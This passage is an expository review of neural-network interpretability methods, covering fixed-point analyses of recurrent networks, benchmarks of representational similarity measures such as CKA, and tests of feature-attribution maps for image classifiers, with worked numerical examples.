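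Suppose a chain has three units, and each passes twice its activation to the next before falling silent. An input of 1 produces activations of 1, 2 and 4, and the last is the output. Variance grows with the square of the activation, so the first unit accounts for just under 5 per cent of it, or 1/(1 + 4 + 16). A researcher who kept 95 per cent of the variance would discard that unit. But adding 0.1 to the first unit at the start raises the output by 0.4, while adding the same amount to the third unit at the end raises it by only 0.1. Qian and Pehlevan found the same kind of mismatch between variance and effect on the output in their activity-efficient networks. Standard training favours small weights, so the problem is probably less serious in ordinary trained networks.

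### Whether agreement confirms an explanation

Fixed-point analysis suggests that a network performs the memory task by storing each combination of bits at its own stable fixed point, and that pulses move the network from one point to another. Thousands of networks fit this description, but that isn't yet validated understanding in Lindsay's sense. They could all fit because they were trained similarly, or because the tool describes them too coarsely to show how they differ.

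Maheswaranathan and colleagues did check some predictions that could have failed. The linear approximation roughly predicted the frequency of the sine waves and the response to an input in the integration task. This supports it as a description of activity near the fixed points, but both checks used behaviour that the networks had already been trained to produce. Starting networks close to their fixed points was a kind of intervention, and it showed where activity goes from there. It didn't show that a network passes through the same states when it receives a pulse, or that it would forget without its stable fixed points.

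Two networks can also have matching graphs but different circuits. Tolmachev and Engel point out that three tanh units are enough for three-bit memory, since each can hold one bit, as in the example above. A single ReLU unit can't hold two stable values, so a ReLU network needs a larger circuit for each bit. Yet the graphs from 2019 looked much the same for both activation functions.

Tolmachev and Engel then tested an explanation in the way Lindsay recommends. Their main task resembled context-dependent integration. The network received two stimuli, called motion and colour, and had to report the direction of whichever one the context cue selected. They fitted a much smaller network, called a latent circuit, to the activity and outputs of each network they analysed. In the latent circuits for ReLU and sigmoid networks, the cue suppressed the units that carried the irrelevant stimulus. In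 those for tanh networks, the cue pushed those units to the flat top of the tanh curve, where more input hardly changes their activity.

The two mechanisms should respond differently to irrelevant stimuli stronger than any in training. Suppose the cue subtracts 3 from the input to a ReLU unit. A stimulus of 1 then has no effect, because max(1 − 3, 0) = 0, but a stimulus of 5 produces an activation of 2. If the cue instead adds 3 to the input of a tanh unit, the same two stimuli produce nearly equal activations of 0.9993 and 1.0000. Strong irrelevant stimuli should therefore influence the decisions of ReLU networks but not those of tanh networks, and simulations confirmed this.

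This result earns Lindsay's highest grade because of the latent circuits, not the fixed points. Tolmachev and Engel fitted these circuits only to the ten best networks of each type, and the fits explained between 71 and 92 per cent of the variance in activity on average. They conclude that matching fixed-point graphs are not enough to show that two networks solve a task in the same way. The 2019 study had already found a difference between activation functions on its integration task.

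### Remembering without stable fixed points

Every network trained on a task might have stable fixed points because the task can't be solved without them. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, tested this by looking for networks that solve the same tasks differently. For each task, they trained 40 ordinary tanh networks, with ten seeds at each of four initial weight scales, and found the usual solutions. They then trained more networks with a penalty for resembling an ordinary one.

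Qian and Pehlevan penalised a network if its activity could predict the activity of the ordinary network. A network could lower some other similarity scores by keeping the usual solution and adding a lot of irrelevant activity, but its activity would still predict the ordinary network's. They excluded the part of the activity that produces the output, because that part has to be similar in any network that solves the task.

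One of the resulting networks performed the three-bit memory task without a stable fixed point for any of the eight combinations. Another had a fixed point at each corner of the cube, but all eight were unstable. Both networks relied on oscillating activity, and their outputs were slightly less accurate than usual. In the integration task, fixed-point analysis still found fixed points in the new networks, but they didn't seem to use them directly to store the total, so a researcher who assumed that any fixed points must be the memory would have misunderstood these networks.

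The new networks usually did worse than ordinary networks on familiar trials, but one did moderately better on both tasks when the inputs were very noisy, a condition outside its training.

Similar alternatives exist close to ordinary solutions. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) started from five tanh networks that had learned three-bit memory. They repeatedly moved the weights in directions that barely affect the output, each time using a few training steps to correct any change in behaviour. In the network they examined most closely, all eight stable fixed points disappeared. Its activity kept drifting within eight separate regions, one for each combination of bits, mostly in directions that don't affect the output. The network still solved the task with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy.

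The fixed-point explanation of the original network was therefore wrong for the altered network, although the two behaved nearly the same. A vaguer explanation, that each memory has its own region of activation space, fitted both. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) fits each network with a linear rule for predicting its next state and compares the rules. Neither CKA nor DSA would have revealed the change, because by both measures the altered network was about as far from the original as a network trained from another seed.

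Huang, Ostrow and colleagues also steered the changes to make the networks as different as possible. One of these networks was less robust to disturbances in its activity, and another gradually lost stored information during long delays. Accuracy on ordinary trials would not have revealed either problem.

### What determines the solution

These alternatives took deliberate effort to find. Ordinary training rarely produces them, partly because of the training method. *KPFlow* (2025) analyses how gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights, changes a recurrent network's activity, and finds that it restricts these changes to a few dimensions. The 2019 networks may therefore agree as much because of gradient descent as because of the tasks.

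*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes several tasks on which ordinary training led networks with identical settings to qualitatively different solutions. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) studied what causes such differences in short-term memory tasks in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, training more than 35,000 networks in total. In the simplest task, the network had to output 0 during a delay and then briefly output 1. Some networks timed the delay by moving past a series of slow points, states where activity barely changes. Others used a limit cycle, a loop that the activity goes around repeatedly.

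Low learning rates, meaning small weight adjustments, made slow points more likely, and long delays favoured limit cycles. In a simplified model, the highest learning rate at which a network can learn the slow-point solution falls with the fourth or fifth power of the delay, so doubling the delay cuts it by a factor of 16 to 32. Most networks also learned limit cycles when the researchers made a seemingly trivial change to the task, specifying what the network should output for 30 milliseconds after its response. In one network, slow points appeared early in training and a limit cycle later replaced them, so the correct explanation depended on when training stopped.

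The two mechanisms can look the same during a trial, so a researcher who recorded only the trial could easily mistake one for the other. After the trial, a network with a limit cycle starts the sequence again, while one with slow points settles down.

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured how four factors affect the variety of solutions. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, with 50 seeds per condition, and stopped training at the same error level within each task. They compared internal dynamics using DSA, and compared weights after matching up the units. To compare behaviour, they doubled the trial or delay length and measured how much the networks' errors varied.

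| Change | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights | Variety in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Stronger feature learning | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Larger network | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Penalty that simplifies the weights | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Feature learning is how much training reshapes a network's internal activity rather than using the random responses it started with. The last row covers penalties that push many weights to zero or reduce the weights to a few dominant patterns.

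The results for harder tasks support what Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle, that a harder task can be solved in fewer ways. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply an explanation of one network to others. But stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike and their behaviour on longer trials less alike, so similar dynamics on familiar trials don't guarantee similar behaviour elsewhere. Larger networks also had less varied dynamics, but Huang, Singh and colleagues kept the strength of feature learning constant as they enlarged the networks. In standard training, larger networks often learn fewer new features, which can make their dynamics more varied.

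This study's results also depended on the choice of tool, because the four factors no longer had consistent effects when the researchers measured variety with SVCCA instead of DSA. They argue that DSA is the better measure for recurrent networks because it follows how activity changes over time, whereas SVCCA treats each moment separately. That is a good reason to prefer DSA here, but it did not detect the loss of all eight fixed points in the altered memory network.

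Another influence is noise, which is plentiful in brains but was absent from the networks in Kurtkaya and colleagues' simplest experiments. *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) shows mathematically that internal noise can favour some solutions over others that would be equally good without it.

Some features can recur even when solutions vary. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures in networks trained to switch between rhythms. In most training runs, the units behind the theta rhythm stayed relatively independent of the others.

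## Similarity measures across vision, language and graph networks

SVCCA, which grouped recurrent networks by architecture, is one of many representational similarity measures. These measures compare two tables of activations, one from each network, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Both networks must receive the same inputs in the same order, but they can have different numbers of units. The measure returns a single number for how similar the tables are, and researchers often read a high number as evidence that the two networks process information similarly.

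### Two ways to compare activations

The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) the de facto standard in machine learning. If X and Y are the two tables, after subtracting each unit's average, then:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. YᵀX measures how strongly each unit in one network varies with each unit in the other, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. The numerator also equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the pair's similarity in X times its similarity in Y. CKA is therefore high when the same pairs of inputs are similar in both networks.

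Information in directions with relatively little variance barely affects CKA. Suppose the four inputs are the combinations of a = ±1 and b = ±1. One network stores a and b in two units, and another stores only a, in one unit. The numerator of CKA is 4² = 16 and the denominator is √32 × 4, so CKA is 0.71. If the first network stores 10a instead of a, CKA rises above 0.999, even though the second network still doesn't store b.

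The k-nearest-neighbour Jaccard similarity finds the k inputs closest to a given input in each network, then divides the number of neighbours the networks share by the number that appear in either list. With k = 2, suppose a photograph of a cat has another cat and a fox as its neighbours in one network, and the same cat and a dog in the other. The networks share one neighbour out of three, so this photograph scores 1/3. The overall score is the average over all inputs. It depends only on each input's nearest neighbours, so it would not change if whole clusters of inputs moved further apart.

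CKA doesn't always give unrelated networks a score of 0. If two networks each have D units that vary independently and at random, their expected CKA on N inputs is roughly D/(N + D). With 3,000 units and 3,000 images, that is 0.5. Units in real networks are correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that greater width and depth inflate common similarity scores. After it corrected for this with a calibration based on shuffling, most of the apparent convergence of large models on one global geometry disappeared, but their agreement on which inputs are near neighbours remained.

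A score far above chance can still reflect a loose match. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) used a nonlinear version of CKA to compare images with their partners in another kind of data. Correct pairs scored 0.72 and random pairs scored 0.01, but replacing every partner with a wrong one that closely resembled it lowered the score only to 0.66.

### What should count as similar

Testing a similarity measure requires pairs of networks whose true similarity is known, but there is no general standard for true similarity. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses two partial substitutes for such a standard. It covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. Seven of the architectures classify images, three are language models, and four are graph networks, which classify items using the links between them, such as citations between papers.

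One substitute is to compare predictions, on the assumption that networks with different outputs should also have different activations. For each architecture and dataset, the benchmark uses ten networks trained from different seeds, which makes 45 pairs. The first test checks whether pairs that a measure rates as less similar differ more in accuracy. Two networks can both be 90 per cent accurate and make different mistakes, so the second test measures how often they disagree on individual inputs and how far apart their predicted probabilities are. In both tests, a measure's score is a rank correlation, where 1 is the best possible value.

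The other substitute is to train groups of networks differently and assume that networks from the same group should be more alike. Each group has five networks. Three of the tests work this way:

- In the random-label test, some groups learn the true labels and others learn data in which a share of the labels is random, so that they have to memorise them.
- In the shortcut test, the training data contain a clue to the answer. For images this is a small coloured dot, whose colour matches the class always, sometimes or only by chance.
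- In the augmentation test, the groups train on differing amounts of altered data, for instance images with added noise or sentences with words swapped and deleted.

For these tests, Klabunde and colleagues rank all pairs by similarity and calculate the area under the precision-recall curve. It equals 1 if every pair from the same group ranks above every mixed pair. A random ranking scores about the share of pairs that come from the same group. That share is 30 of 105 pairs, or 0.29, with three groups of five, and 20 of 45, or 0.44, with two groups of five. The same score can therefore be better than guessing on one network and worse on another.

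The sixth test compares layers within one network. It assumes that layers close together are more alike than layers far apart, and its score is the rank correlation between similarity and closeness.

### No measure works everywhere

Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph networks. Jaccard similarity did best on images, and neighbour-based measures in general did well on graphs. Neither SVCCA nor representational similarity analysis (RSA) stood out. RSA, a common choice in neuroscience, correlates two networks' lists of distances between inputs.

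A rank shows only how a measure did against its competitors. The actual scores vary as much as the ranks do, as shown by three measures applied to one network from each field. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) is related to SVCCA but gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the activity. Each cell lists the scores for GraphSAGE (a graph network), BERT (a language model) and ResNet18 (an image classifier), in that order.

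| Test | CKA | Jaccard | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.27, −0.06, 0.36 | 0.28, 0.17, −0.11 | −0.05, −0.33, −0.02 |
| Output difference | 0.58, 0.48, 0.30 | 0.42, 0.54, 0.36 | 0.38, −0.32, 0.13 |
| Random labels | 0.66, 0.59, 1.00 | 0.43, 0.35, 1.00 | 0.44, 0.27, 0.81 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00, 0.38, 1.00 | 0.83, 0.64, 1.00 | 0.43, 0.32, 0.99 |
| Augmentation | 0.75, 0.61, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.39, 0.79 | 0.57, 0.35, 0.90 |
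| Order of layers | 0.89, 0.96, 0.87 | 0.97, 0.96, 0.55 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.11 |

PWCCA ordered the layers of GraphSAGE and BERT almost perfectly but failed on ResNet18, so testing it only on the first two networks would not have revealed the problem. Part of the failure may come from how the benchmark handles convolutional layers, which have an activation for every position in the image. Measures based on canonical correlation, such as PWCCA, need more inputs than units, because otherwise they can find perfect correlations between any two tables of activations. For measures with this limitation, Klabunde and colleagues counted image positions as extra inputs and then kept only one value in 49, a workaround they call suboptimal.

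The measures' scores in the benchmark varied with both architecture and dataset. On the same film reviews, CKA's correlation with accuracy differences was −0.06 for BERT, 0.66 for its variant ALBERT and 0.48 for the newer model SmolLM2. CKA separated the random-label groups perfectly for a standard graph network trained on a large collection of computer science papers, but scored 0.43 for the same type of network trained on Cora, a much smaller citation dataset. PWCCA ordered the layers of a graph attention network perfectly on both citation datasets, but scored 0.37 on a graph of Flickr photographs.

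Small changes to a measure can also affect its results. Two of the 24 measures rotate one table to fit the other as closely as possible and differ only in whether they first scale both tables to the same overall size. On BERT's random-label test, the version with scaling scored 0.49 and the version without scored 0.86. The overall size of the activations probably carried information about how BERT had been trained.

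### Are the right answers right?

A low score on one of these tests can mean that the measure is poor or that the assumption behind the test is wrong. The assumption about layers is the easiest to doubt. In a network trained to compress and then rebuild an image, the first and last layers should resemble each other more than either resembles the middle. A measure that correctly showed this would fail the test. The assumption is more plausible for the classifiers in ReSi, and Klabunde and colleagues took activations only from points that no shortcut connection bypasses. But a classifier can change the geometry of its activations in one layer and partly restore it in the next. Layers of an untrained network would probably pass as well, since each one transforms the output of the one before, so a good score doesn't show that a measure responds to anything the network learned.

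The random-label test has a different weakness. In the graph version, each network in a group memorises its own set of random labels. There is little reason to expect two networks that memorised different labels to resemble each other, yet the test counts it as an error if they don't.

Klabunde and colleagues checked whether the groups behaved differently and dropped those that did not separate clearly. For the image shortcuts, they tested the networks on pictures with randomly coloured dots, and networks that had relied on the dots lost accuracy. Changing the input in this way gives direct evidence that the groups used different information. However, dropping the groups that were hardest to tell apart makes the test of the similarity measures easier. Klabunde and colleagues also acknowledge that networks with identical behaviour could still work differently inside.

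Predictions are also an uncertain standard. Two networks with the same activations before the final classifier may still give different answers because their classifiers differ. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compared activations separately for ImageNet photographs on which models agreed and photographs on which they disagreed. According to measures of global similarity, the models' activations were more alike on the photographs where they disagreed. The statistics are also weaker than they would be with 45 independent pairs, since each of the ten networks appears in nine pairs.

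Other researchers judge similarity measures by different standards. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared nine measures with the behaviour of 19 vision models and found that linearly predicting one model's activations from another's, a common method in neuroscience, matched behaviour only moderately well. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) proposes checking whether a measure can tell apart models with different architectures or training. The best measure depends on which differences between networks the researcher wants to find. By the 2025 paper's standard, SVCCA succeeded when it grouped recurrent networks by architecture, but this grouping was a distraction for a researcher who wanted to know whether those networks solved their task in the same way.

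### Comparing several layers at once

Five of ReSi's six tests use only the last hidden layer, so they can miss differences that arise earlier. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) introduces versions of CKA and a related measure, distance correlation, that combine several layers. For each layer, the method converts the table of similarities between inputs into probabilities for a random walk, in which steps between more similar inputs are more likely. It then multiplies the layers' tables together, so two inputs are strongly connected if likely steps through successive layers lead from one to the other. The final score compares the two networks' combined tables.

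On film reviews, combining layers raised CKA's correlation with accuracy differences from −0.06 to 0.43 for BERT and from 0.48 to 0.58 for SmolLM2. The combined version of distance correlation had a correlation of 0.74 with differences in SmolLM2's outputs, compared with 0.57 for the best of the 24 older measures. But for BERT's outputs, the combined measures scored at most 0.40, below the 0.56 of an older neighbour-based measure. For ResNet18, combining layers lowered CKA's correlation with accuracy differences from 0.36 to 0.17. Results on graph networks were mixed.

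The best choice of layers also depended on the test, with layers spread throughout the network working best for accuracy and the deepest layers working best for outputs. Khandait and Gerken report scores for the choices that worked best, whereas the older measures used only one layer, so the comparison favours the new measures. A fairer test would fix the choice of layers on some networks and then apply it to others. A separate benchmark, in which a smaller BERT model was tested on unfamiliar kinds of sentences, provides some evidence of this kind. The combined version of CKA also did better than ordinary CKA there, although none of the correlations was strong.

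### Identifying a network that is already known

Neuroscientists use similarity scores to decide which artificial network is the best model of a brain area. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether this method can identify the right architecture. They began with Brain-Score, a public benchmark that rates networks by how well they predict recordings from monkeys' visual cortex. Very different architectures got nearly the same score. In three of the four brain areas, the standard deviation of scores across networks was below 0.03.

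Such close scores could mean that the networks model the brain equally well, or that the comparison can't distinguish them. To find out which, Han and colleagues replaced the brain recordings with activations from a known network. The candidates were three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), the recurrent network CORnet-S, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. Each also served as the target. The correct candidate had the same architecture and training data as the target but a different seed, except for MLP-Mixer, where it was an exact copy.

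Han and colleagues showed all the networks 3,200 images of synthetic objects and recorded the activations of 3,000 units from each target layer. They compared candidates with targets using linear regression and centered kernel alignment (CKA). The regression predicted each target unit's activation from a weighted sum of a candidate's activations. They fitted the weights on some of the images, tested them on the rest, and used the median correlation between predicted and actual activations as the score.

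Regression gave the correct architecture the highest score for most target layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. Some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, matched the recurrent CORnet-S best, so a researcher relying on the score would have wrongly concluded that the network was recurrent. CKA ranked the correct candidate first for every target, though sometimes by a small margin. The margin grew when Han and colleagues used all the target's units instead of 3,000.

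These conditions are much easier than those in a real brain study because the networks produce no noise, researchers can record thousands of units from one layer, and the correct model is among the candidates. Han and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on what the method can achieve with brains. AlexNet also predicted the brain recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, so a better brain model would be hard to distinguish by its score.

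They then looked at how the choice of images affects the result, using an index of how far the correct candidate stands out:

index = (correct score − average wrong score) / (correct score + average wrong score)

If the correct candidate scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2/1.4, or 0.14. Photographs and images of synthetic objects gave a higher index than images of texture and noise. Han and colleagues conclude that researchers should use more natural images. However, the texture and noise set had only 135 images, while every other set had at least 3,000. By the formula for random units, two unrelated networks with 3,000 independent units each would have a CKA of 0.96 on 135 inputs and 0.5 on 3,000. A small set of images can therefore bring all the scores closer together, whatever the images show.

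A scientist may not expect any candidate to match the brain exactly and may only want to know whether the brain works more like a convolutional network or a transformer. For this, Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets, none of which was among the candidates. They looked for layers where the average scores of the two types did not differ significantly:

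| Target | Undecided layers with CKA | Undecided layers with regression |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 7 | 1 |

Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks often overlapped, so comparing one convolutional network with one transformer could easily have led to the wrong conclusion. Han and colleagues suggest designing images to which the architectures should respond differently. For instance, testing whether distant parts of an image affect each other's processing could help distinguish a network with only local connections from one in which every unit connects to every other.

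### Information present and information used

Measures of similarity between activations leave out what the rest of the network does with them. The small network B from the earlier adding example shows this. Its hidden activations were the same whether it output a + b or a and b separately, so any such measure would rate the two versions as identical, although lesioning the second unit harmed only one of them. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA and SVCCA, like CKA, depend only on the activations, so changing the weights applied to those activations can't change the score.

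Braun and colleagues simulated linear networks and measured how accurately one network's activations predicted another's. The accuracy depended mainly on the type of solution each network had learned, and much less on whether the two computed the same function.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) takes a more favourable view. If a network's function means what someone could predict from its activations, similar activations do guarantee similar function. When each set of activations can be linearly reconstructed from the other, any linear readout of one has an equivalent for the other. This is a good reason to use similarity measures to find out what later layers could do with the information, but not what they actually do with it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats carrying information and using it as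 separate criteria for saying that a network represents something.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital 'R'*, argue that an intervention is needed to show that a system uses a representation. They illustrate this with two models that predict the average response of a brain area that responds strongly to faces. Both models draw on the same layer of AlexNet, but the first can give weight to every unit, while the second uses only a few units, all with positive weights. The two predicted the responses to 1,000 new images about equally well. Prince and colleagues then lesioned the 1 per cent of AlexNet's units that mattered most in each model and measured the loss of accuracy in each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The two patterns of damage correlated at only 0.149. The second model's lesion impaired several categories whose photographs often include faces, such as trombones,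 while the first model's impaired categories such as container ships.

The result shows that two models can predict the same recordings but differ in which units matter. Finding out which model is right about the brain would require disrupting the brain area itself. Such experiments are possible but difficult, which is one reason similarity scores are common. Grujičić and Illari discuss two recent methods that compare networks with brains by intervening.

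In artificial networks, researchers can also create the difference they want a measure to detect. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained 20 ordinary convolutional networks to read handwritten digits, and 20 more with an extra objective that pushed units to specialise in single digits. Both groups were about 98.5 per cent accurate. Their average CKA similarity to ordinary networks was 0.976 in both cases, and RSA didn't distinguish the groups either. But the specialised networks were less accurate on heavily blurred digits, at 28.2 per cent compared with 31.8 per cent for the ordinary networks, and estimates of which units contributed to each answer also differed.

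Bertram and colleagues instead compare how the units within each network relate to one another. They treat each unit's responses to all the inputs as a point, then compare the shapes of the two networks' clouds of points. By this measure, similarity to ordinary networks was 0.958 for the ordinary group and 0.502 for the specialised group. The measure detects a difference that CKA misses, but like CKA, it uses only activations, and Bertram and colleagues do not claim that it identifies causal circuits.

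*Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* tests whether similarity measures reflect the information a network uses. It ablates groups of units and records the change in the network's performance and the change in how well a linear classifier can read the answer from the remaining activations. It then checks how closely each similarity measure tracks each change. A measure that tracks only the change in the classifier's performance responds to information that is present, whether or not the network uses it. ReSi compares only intact networks, so even CKA's first place among language models is not evidence that CKA can show which information those models use.

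## Feature attribution across image classifiers

Feature attribution tries to show which parts of an input a network used to produce a particular output, by scoring each part for its importance. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels, and the scores are usually displayed as a heat map over the image. If a classifier labels a photograph "cat" but the map is brightest on the sofa, the classifier may have relied on the sofa. A researcher could check this by editing out the sofa and running the classifier again.

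### Three ways to score a pixel

Let x be the image and F the score the network gives to one class. A plain gradient map measures how strongly F responds to a tiny change in each pixel:

|∂F/∂x|

This can mislead if F has levelled off. Suppose the image has one pixel, F = min(x, 1) and x = 2. A tiny change makes no difference, so the gradient is 0, although F would fall from 1 to 0 if the pixel turned black. Integrated gradients avoids the problem by adding up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x′, often a black one, to the real image:

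(x − x′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x dt

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the pixel's score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full change in F. However, the score depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, x − x′ is 0 for every black pixel, so black pixels always score 0, even if the classifier recognises crows by their black colour.

Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. Let A₁(p), A₂(p) and so on be the activations of a convolutional layer's feature maps at position p. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of F over all positions in a map to get that map's weight, α, and then combines the maps:

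score at position p = max(α₁A₁(p) + α₂A₂(p) + …, 0)

The layer's grid is coarse, often 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide.

Researchers have tested such maps in four main ways:

| Test | What a good result can establish |
|---|---|
| Randomise the network's weights | The map depends on what the network learned |
| Remove the highest-scoring pixels and retrain | Those pixels held information about the label that the remaining pixels can't replace |
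| Use synthetic images with known relevant pixels | The map picks out pixels that are related to the label |
| Compare with experts' outlines | The map agrees with where specialists see the disease |

None of these tests directly checks which pixels the original network relied on.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps from trained networks with maps from the same networks after randomising their weights. They used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and two smaller networks, one convolutional and one a multilayer perceptron, trained on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They randomised one layer after another, starting from the output, and measured how similar the maps remained to the originals. They also trained the smaller networks on shuffled labels until the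 networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared the resulting maps with those from normal training.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. For every network and dataset tested, randomizing the weights hardly changed the maps from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient map that discards negative values as the gradient passes back through each ReLU. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which highlights sharp transitions in an image without using a network. Such maps are easy to believe because people would expect a bird classifier to use the edges of the bird.

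After randomisation, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of the bird, and the pixels with the largest absolute scores were largely the same. But the signed scores became almost unrelated to the original ones as soon as the top layers were randomised. A researcher who displays only absolute values could therefore mistake an untrained network's map for a trained one's. The outline remains partly because the method multiplies by x − x′, the difference between the image and the baseline. Images of handwritten digits have a black background, so with a black baseline the map is zero outside the digit, whatever the weights are.

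*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of images can decide the outcome for other methods too. The paper's experiments used pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradient maps and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network, so guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, which would make their maps look alike. The two-object version is also closer to a test of what the network uses, since only one of the objects determines the label.

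Like other comparisons with untrained networks, the original test is only a minimal requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a transformer-type classifier and found that the classifier's maps changed a great deal. The paper took this as a sign that the maps show what the model sees, but the test cannot establish that.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct test is to replace the highest-scoring pixels with a constant colour and measure how much accuracy the network loses. But the network wasn't trained on pictures altered this way, so it may fail because they look strange rather than because they lack information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of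 ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fell from 76.68 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, which showed that most of the information needed to name the objects was still there.

Remove-and-retrain removes the pixels that each attribution map ranks highest from both the training and the test images, then trains a new network from scratch. The larger the drop in accuracy, the better the map's score. A small artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, shows the benefit of retraining. The worst possible ranking put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly under this ranking, as if it were a good one, but with retraining it didn't fall until 12 features were gone.

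Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of attribution methods with ResNet-50 on three sets of photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They trained five networks for each altered dataset. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random, and no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both make 15 noisy copies of an image and compute a map for each. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these maps, and VarGrad takes their variance. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them, was no improvement.

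These findings held on all three datasets, but the best combination varied. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad worked best with plain gradients on ImageNet and Food 101. On Birdsnap, they worked best with guided backpropagation, the method that had failed the weight test. Every network was a ResNet-50, so the experiment can't show whether architecture affects the results.

An obvious criticism is that the retrained network is not the one the map was meant to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) says the test therefore measures how well a method finds the key features of the dataset more than how well it explains a particular model. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely also informative to the original network. They accept that accuracy may not drop if other pixels carry the same information, and suggest removing pixels in several steps to detect this.

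A two-pixel example shows why the reply isn't enough. Suppose the left and right pixels always have the same value, that value determines the label, and the original network uses only the left pixel. A correct map highlights only the left pixel. If a researcher removes that pixel and retrains, the new network uses the right one and accuracy stays at 100 per cent, so the correct map gets the worst possible score. A map that wrongly highlights both pixels gets the best score, because removing both leaves the new network with no information about the label. Such redundancy is common in photographs, as the 63.53 per cent accuracy suggests.

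The test also favours blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished maps in ways that could not add information about the network, yet the scores often improved. On three image datasets, blurrier maps tended to score better. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that Grad-CAM did well on the test and suggested that Grad-CAM's smooth maps might be the reason. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method raised their score to a similar level. A likely explanation is that neighbouring pixels have similar values, so a new network can fill in scattered gaps but can't recover a whole missing patch.

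Plain gradients did worse than random removal. Scattered gaps alone don't explain this, because random removal also leaves scattered gaps. The positions of the missing pixels may have traced the object, which the new network could then use to predict the label.

### Images with known relevant pixels

Synthetic images avoid retraining because their makers decide which pixels matter. For *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) generated sets of 40,000 grey images, 64 pixels wide, containing T-shaped and L-shaped blocks like those in Tetris, and used them to pose four problems. In the linear problem, the network had to tell a T near one corner from an L near the opposite corner. In the multiplicative one, the shape changed the strength of the background instead of being added to it. In the third, the shapes moved and rotated. In the fourth, an XOR problem, the label depended on whether the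 two shapes had the same brightness sign. The backgrounds were random noise, smoothed noise or ImageNet photographs.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on a linear classifier, a multilayer perceptron and a convolutional network, using only networks that were at least 80 per cent accurate. One measure was the share of an attribution map's total importance that fell on the relevant pixels. No method was best overall, and a simple edge filter beat nearly all the methods in the moving-shape and XOR problems with smoothed backgrounds.

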